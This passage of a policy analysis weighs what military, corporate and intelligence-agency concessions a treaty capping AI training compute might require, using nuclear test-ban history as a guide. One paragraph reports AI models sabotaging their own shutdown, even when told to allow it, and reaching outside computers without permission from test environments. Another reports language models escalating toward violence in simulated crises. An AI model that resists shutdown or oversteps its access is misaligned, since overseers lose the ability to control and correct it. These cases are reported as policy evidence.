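A president could avoid some of these concessions by exempting the armed forces from the treaty. Steven Miller's account of earlier negotiations suggests that the military would start by getting the terms it disliked removed before anyone signed. The 1963 treaty was still worthwhile with an exemption for underground tests, because it stopped most of the fallout. An exemption for military AI would be much more damaging, because a military data center could train the very system the treaty was supposed to prevent, and the other side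 would have no way of knowing. If the negotiators refused such an exemption, the president would probably have to compensate the military in some other way.

### Reasons to expect a low price

AI worries people more than long-range warheads did in 2010. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in September that Americans were "deeply concerned" about AI and that the country urgently needed an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill. Voting against a popular treaty might therefore hurt senators politically, but Kennedy still had to satisfy the Chiefs even though the 1963 test ban was popular.

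The military also has its own reasons to fear general AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI systems sometimes act against their owners' orders. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' computers without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Even Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that finding a way to control the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", although they reject a treaty for that purpose.

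Officers who share this fear might accept a limit on the most capable systems for little in return. They could also decide that better controls on their own systems would be enough. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules requiring that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it off, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such rules protect a commander from an unreliable weapon without a treaty, though they do not restrain a rival.

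The officers who would testify about a treaty may soon have to study general AI. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate proposed a Pentagon committee on the subject that would include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the second-ranking officers of the services. If they concluded that nobody could reliably control general AI, they would be persuasive supporters of a limit, but they might equally conclude that the United States had to build it first.

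A president could also avoid the two-thirds vote. The Obama administration made the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a political agreement so that it would not need ratification, and the Trump–Xi understanding did not go to the Senate either. But Trump later left the Iran deal, and voluntary promises are often weak. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found companies had kept, on average, only 53 percent of their earlier AI commitments to the White House.

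A binding limit on AI training would need legislation from Congress in any case. The MIRI draft requires each country to pass laws punishing people who do banned research, and a president cannot create new crimes by signing an agreement. Having both houses approve the agreement as a bill would take fewer Senate votes than the two-thirds needed for a treaty, though supporters of a bill usually need 60 to end debate. It would also give the House a chance to set terms. It is unclear whether the 1961 law on reducing American armaments would apply to a general-purpose AI model that civilians also use.

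Finally, an AI treaty would probably require little new compensation because Congress is already expanding military AI without one. The committee that approved the rules on autonomous weapons also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. A president could present plans like these as compensation at little extra cost, much as Nixon did with Trident and the B-1.

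Legislators already tend to combine limits on military AI with support for more of it. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons or carrying out mass surveillance of Americans (Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). She also said that the country had to win the AI race against China. This combination resembles the 1963 safeguards, although there is no evidence that she added the statement about China to win votes.

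A compensation deal seems likely for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would cover military systems, allow no standby capability and need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. It seems unnecessary for agreements like the ones Trump has made so far. A treaty between these two is hardest to judge, such as one with a limit high enough to spare every model the Pentagon now uses or plans to buy. The military might ask for very little in return, because it would be giving up something it did not yet have. The Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty unanimously in similar circumstances in 1967. But AI developers could soon reach the limit, and the Pentagon would then have programs to defend.

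### AI companies and intelligence agencies

The government owned the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s it could pay them to accept a test ban. Private companies build general AI, and they have far more money at stake. Congress spent about $5.3 billion a year on nuclear weapons work after testing ended. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That valuation presumably depends on building better models, which the MIRI draft would prohibit, and no plausible federal program could make up the lost value.

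The companies want different things. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Accepting a limit below the size of their existing models would be a much bigger step than asking for oversight, but their position suggests that some companies might support a milder treaty that also restrained their rivals. Nvidia would find a treaty like the MIRI draft harder to accept, because it restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips.

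If companies did bargain, they would probably ask for government contracts for permitted AI or for money for safety research. The MIRI draft would have the agency interview former AI researchers and track where they work, in case they continue their old research elsewhere. Paying them to do permitted safety research would make them easier to track. The Joint Chiefs made a similar request in 1963, when they asked for laboratories that could keep their scientists. The chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 shows that companies can help a treaty pass, though that treaty threatened much less of their business than an AI treaty would.

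Concessions to the companies would not by themselves satisfy the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 about limits on military use, and they might disagree again about a treaty. A contract for military AI might please both, but a company that wanted firm restrictions on such work could oppose the package because of it.

Intelligence agencies would have more influence than they had over most nuclear treaties, because the MIRI proposal gives them much of the work. Scher and colleagues expect them to help find the world's existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, electricity consumption and informants as well as inspections. Senators would ask the agencies whether they could do this, and a doubtful answer might defeat the treaty. The agencies would have good reason to request more money and staff before giving a confident answer. Such spending would resemble the monitoring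 safeguard of 1963, and the treaty's supporters would have little reason to object.

The same agencies would also lose something, because they would have to place their own large chip clusters under international monitoring and could not replace the models they use for cyber operations with more powerful ones. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would take national security into account when deciding how to monitor each site. An agency that feared for its secrets would probably want a much firmer promise.

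### What China's military might want

The Chinese military's demands are the most speculative part of the question. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that Chinese ratification depends on strategic calculation and on bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The military could therefore demand compensation without a public vote, and outsiders might never learn what it received.

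The Chinese military's demands would depend on whether a limit helped China or held it back. Dodge and Hochberg think China would gain because a slowdown would give it time to catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But if both countries stopped at once and kept their existing models, American forces would keep the better ones. Chinese officers might object to that, just as Admiral Katō objected to a smaller Japanese navy in 1930.

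Advanced chips would be an obvious thing for China to ask for. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best AI chip China could buy with a license, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. Freer sales under a treaty would help make up for that and could win support in Beijing, but they would also anger the American senators whose votes the president would need to ratify it.

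China's military might instead ask to finish its current projects first, as China and France finished a round of nuclear tests before signing the test ban. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have more reason to refuse, because a last large training run might produce the kind of system the treaty was supposed to prevent, whereas the last nuclear tests gave each country more data about its weapons.

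## What compensation through military AI would cause

If a president had to compensate the armed forces for a treaty limiting general AI, more money for the military AI the treaty still allowed would be an obvious offer. The package below is only an illustration, because no government has proposed one. It adapts the four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963 to a treaty that, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.

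| 1963 safeguard | Hypothetical AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Aggressive underground testing | A large program of narrow military AI, such as software for drones, sensors and logistics |
| Modern laboratories that keep their scientists | Laboratories that keep AI researchers and computing power employed |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | Chips and staff ready to resume training general models |
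| Better monitoring of foreign testing | Better monitoring of chips and data centers in rival countries |

Monitoring would probably strengthen the treaty, but a standby capability could help destroy it. The effects of the other two parts depend on what the money is spent on.

### A program of narrow military AI

Narrow programs could produce methods and hardware that also help general AI. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural-network design that they tested mainly on translation and that became the basis of general-purpose language models. That year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgments to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and developers later used the same technique to make chatbots follow instructions. Graphics chips were first developed for video games and are now used to train large models.

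Military research has spread in a similar way. In 2005 a Stanford team won a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project. The race gave industry skilled people and ideas, but they went into self-driving cars, another narrow application.

A drone program might contribute even less to general AI. Software that recognizes vehicles in infrared video has to run on a small chip inside the drone, and training a general model on that video would improve it very little. Commercial developers also spend so much that extra military money would hardly change today's pace of progress. But under a strict treaty, those developers would have stopped their largest projects, and a well-funded military program could become one of the main places where methods kept improving.

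The program would also be hard to keep narrow. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, point out that a military can reuse a logistics or surveillance model for targeting. The Pentagon's plans already mix narrow and general work. In April 2026 it requested $500 million for projects that include AI for intelligence reporting and cyber operations, according to its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Much of that work suits a general language model.

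*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compared past successes and failures and concluded that arms control needs a clear, simple line between what it permits and what it bans. A limit on computing comes closer to this than a list of permitted uses. Under the draft treaty, a country could train a model with up to 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, without telling anyone. For a training run between 10²² operations and the 10²⁴ limit, it would have to report the run in advance and submit all its code. The armed forces would surely object to giving an international agency the code for a weapon.

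More military AI would also affect how wars are fought, whatever its effect on general AI. On February 28, 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that traced the probable cause to old data in the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which still listed the school as a military compound. People can make the same mistake with an old map, but faster targeting gives them less time to notice it.

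General models could bring other dangers if militaries used the compensation to put them into command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old, and a simulation is a poor guide to how officers would use them. But a treaty that limited only the training of new models would not stop a military from using existing ones in command systems.

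### Laboratories that keep their researchers

A laboratory program would give AI researchers a reason not to move to a country outside the treaty or work in secret. The most important group may be small. An annotation to the draft treaty quotes David Luan, then head of Amazon's general AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a leading model. Paying them would cost little compared with buying the chips they use.

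The drafters also mention the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian research work. It grew out of a 1991 American program to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Sam Nunn, who had bargained with Carter over SALT II, was one of that program's sponsors.

However, AI researchers with plenty of computing power might make the treaty's limit less effective by finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Suppose new methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that had once required 8 × 10²⁴, about twice the proposal's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

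The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods and into ways of spreading training across many small computers. The laboratories could still study how existing models work, test them for dangerous behavior and protect them from theft. The draft encourages countries to fund some of this work.

Such a program would resemble the stewardship of nuclear warheads after testing stopped. But the chips that researchers use to study an AI model can also train a new one, whereas a laser that compresses hydrogen pellets cannot produce a new warhead by itself. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, the 2017 work on learning from human judgments, which was partly safety research, helped make chatbots commercially useful.

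### A standby capability

A standby data center with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of the draft's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $3 billion, not counting the building or the power supply.

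Developing a new model would take longer, because engineers also have to prepare data, fix faults and train the model further for particular tasks. But a standby staff could do much of this work in advance. A single large training run might then be enough to produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

The argument for a standby capability is that it makes cheating less rewarding. If the United States could restart within weeks, China would gain only a short lead by breaking the treaty first. The Joint Chiefs made a similar argument about a sudden series of Soviet tests. The argument is persuasive if a short lead matters little. But if a few weeks could be decisive, as many people who fear superintelligence believe, each country would have a reason to restart first for fear that the other was about to.

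A rival might even attack the data center. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. The draft treaty would allow sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against a country that "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence in violation of its terms. A large data center with its training staff on call could easily look like evidence of that intention. The 1963 test ban is a somewhat reassuring precedent, since it survived several years in which American crews practiced for atmospheric tests, but it did not authorize the Soviet Union to bomb Johnston Atoll.

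A standby AI center would probably last longer than the atmospheric testing capability did. Unlike the launch pads at Johnston Atoll, a data center could be useful every day, running the military's existing models while it stayed ready for training.

The Pentagon already wants something close to this. Its April request included $46.0 billion for AI computing, mainly in government-owned facilities, and part of this would support a "strategic training core". The money was in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass separately from the annual spending bills. In June, Senate appropriators doubted that Congress would pass another such package, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*. If the Pentagon still lacked the money when a treaty came up for approval, the data centers would be a natural demand, like the new uranium and plutonium plants Kyl demanded in 2010,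 but they might also be the most dangerous concession a president could make.

### Better monitoring

Without monitoring, a state can violate a treaty in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Of the 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that Wan and colleagues examined, nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

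Money for monitoring can also benefit later treaties. In 1988 the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The agency later trained inspectors for START I, and its successor did similar work for New START. An office that tracked AI chips could be just as useful if governments replaced one AI treaty with another.

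Inspectors would need new methods. Under the intermediate-range treaty, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's inner workings whether it will cause harm. The lack of such a test matters less for a limit on training, which inspectors could check by monitoring the chips. The draft suggests using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning some of a center's declared work to see whether the results match. It also calls for more research on such methods.

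The armed forces would have their own reason to support this research. Under the draft, if inspectors could not be confident that a group of chips was obeying the treaty, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Better methods would let the military keep more of its computers running.

Monitoring has drawbacks. Information about a rival's data centers that helps an inspector would also help someone planning an attack. Closer surveillance would also produce false alarms, and the 1979 dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba showed how much trouble a militarily unimportant discovery can cause. These problems seem smaller than the risk of having no way to detect a violation.

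### What one or two percentage points would cost

In 1979 Nunn and his allies asked for defense spending to grow one or two percentage points a year faster than Carter had promised. A similar demand would now cost much more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 proposes $1,072.7 billion, according to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. This excludes nuclear warheads and military construction, which other bills fund.

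The table starts from the committee's figure and assumes that the budget would otherwise only keep up with inflation. All amounts are in fiscal 2027 dollars.

| Extra real growth each year | First year | Fifth year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $10.7 billion | $54.7 billion | $163 billion |
| 2 percentage points | $21.5 billion | $111.6 billion | $331 billion |

The totals rise quickly because each year's increase stays in the budget and the next one is added to it. A single 1 percent increase, kept for five years, would cost about $54 billion.

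Military AI spending is spread across many parts of the budget, so no single figure can be compared with these sums. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026. In its first year, one extra percentage point would therefore pay for a large expansion of military AI.

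Besides the $46.0 billion for AI computing, the Pentagon's 2027 request included $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Two percentage points would cover less than a fifth of the combined amount in the first year. Over five years, though, even one point would add up to more than both requests.

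Some of the money would pay for things the Pentagon intended to buy anyway. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, suggested that if Congress did not pass the $350 billion package, the Pentagon would buy fewer of its most advanced traditional weapons in order to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). If so, extra money for drones might mostly save some ships and aircraft from cuts, and the package would affect AI less than one would expect from its price.

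### Programs that outlast the treaty

Compensation also creates groups with an interest in keeping the money coming. The submarine cruise missile that Laird requested after SALT I received $4 million in its first year. More than half a century later, the Senate committee's bill would fund new multiyear contracts for that missile's descendant, the Tomahawk, and add $250 million for a new nuclear-armed cruise missile that ships or submarines could launch.

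An AI program could grow much faster. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones and other autonomous systems, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. Congress may provide only a fraction of that, but even the $3 billion that the Senate committee proposed to add would create contracts and jobs, and some officers' careers would come to depend on the program.

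Companies that sell AI to the military already argue publicly for more funding. Adam Lackey, who works for the AI planning software company Onebrief, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) that Congress should set aside money specifically for AI software. He acknowledges his company's interest. He writes that investors in defense technology companies expect a return and that most of these companies depend on government contracts to provide it. By his account, the sector still receives less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract money, so a compensation package could make it far more powerful.

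Compensation through military AI might make that AI harder to control later. Scharre and Lamberth cite research by Sean Watts, who found that countries tend to resist limits on weapons that their forces already use widely. A treaty on general AI that funded thousands of autonomous weapons could therefore hinder a later treaty on autonomous weapons.

These groups would not always win, and they might not oppose the treaty. Carter canceled the B-1 bomber despite its supporters. A company that sells narrow drone software could benefit from a limit on general AI, which would protect it from competitors with more capable models. AI developers already have such large commercial interests that military contracts may add little to their influence.

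### Is the spending worth it?

Someone who believes that general AI could escape human control has good reason to agree to this compensation. Compared with that danger, $163 billion over five years is modest, and some of it would be spent without a treaty. The 1963 test ban was worth having even though both superpowers improved their weapons through underground tests. By the same reasoning, a treaty that prevented superintelligence would be worth having even if it resulted in more drones.

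The opposing view is that the package would fund what the treaty is meant to control. The 1963 compensation left the test ban's main benefit intact, but money for AI laboratories and data centers would pay for the people and chips needed to break an AI treaty. China might also conclude that the United States was using the agreement to gain time.

People also disagree about which kind of AI is most dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz consider military AI a pressing near-term problem and worry that focusing on superintelligence leads people to neglect it. For anyone who shares their view, the package would increase an existing danger in order to reduce a distant one.

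The choice depends largely on whether inspectors can enforce the limit on training. If they can, more drones might cause serious harm in war, but they would not bring a banned general model much closer. If they can't, any extra data center could be used to train one. By that test, the narrow program looks tolerable but a standby capability does not. The laboratories fall in between, because the danger depends on what they research and how much computing power they have.

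### Safer ways to pay

Several changes could make the package less harmful, but most would also make it less attractive to the people it is supposed to persuade. No one has asked senators about these options, so the estimates below of how each change would affect political support are based on earlier bargains.

| Change | Main benefit | Likely cost in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in monitoring, cyber defense and secure communications | Adds little to general AI | Small, though some hawks would want weapons |
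| Tie the money to the treaty's survival | Gives recipients a reason to defend the treaty | Moderate to large |
| Set expiry dates | Makes Congress reconsider each program | Moderate, especially among appropriators |
| Match limits on both sides | Slows a race in permitted weapons | Uncertain |
| Exclude standby training capacity | Gives inspectors more time to act | Probably the largest |

Secure communications may be the safest item. Militaries want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator, so links that resist jamming would reduce the need for autonomy. Defenses against drones would also be fairly safe. The Pentagon has requested $14.4 billion for them, partly to protect more than 250 sites. Cyber defense is riskier, because a model that finds security flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. The treaty's supporters would easily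 accept most of this spending. Senators who wanted more offensive weapons might consider it a poor substitute, as Katō considered aircraft a poor substitute for submarines.

Under Carter's bargain over SALT II, the MX missile and the larger budget went ahead even though the treaty was never ratified. Congress could avoid this weakness in an AI treaty by writing into each year's spending law that certain funds were available only while the treaty remained in force. This condition would work well for monitoring, since inspectors would have less to do without a treaty, but badly for weapons. If the treaty collapsed, hawks would think the country needed the weapons more than ever, and Congress could restore the money within days. A senator who worried about a collapse would therefore dislike the condition, and a company that depended on the money might not take it seriously.

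The people who write the spending bills would oppose expiry dates. The Senate committee complained that the Pentagon had put too many important programs into one-time requests, and wrote that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". It also noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-time sum almost a year after Congress provided it. Kyl had similar worries about the weapons plants in 2010. A five-year program that Congress had to renew might be an acceptable compromise, although its contractors would lobby for renewal.

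Limits on both countries' permitted weapons could reassure each military that the other was not using the treaty to get ahead. Scharre and Lamberth consider reciprocity a key reason that countries continue to want arms control. Some hawks might vote for a treaty that also restrained Chinese drones. Others would object that the limits took away part of their compensation, and that inspectors could not tell whether a drone was autonomous, since a software update can change that. A limit on the size of each military data center would be easier to check, but it would take longer to negotiate and the Pentagon would have more to lose.

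Leaving out standby training capacity would remove the most dangerous part of the package, but it would deny the armed forces the ability to restart quickly, which the Joint Chiefs insisted on in 1963. A president might offer a less risky form of standby capacity. The draft treaty would let inspectors slow the connections between chips so that a data center could run existing models but could not easily train large new ones. The military would keep its computers, and rebuilding the connections would take time and might alert inspectors. Some officers and senators would probably accept this if the package also funded enough monitoring to make them confident of catching a Chinese violation early, but those who wanted to be able to restart at once would still oppose the treaty.
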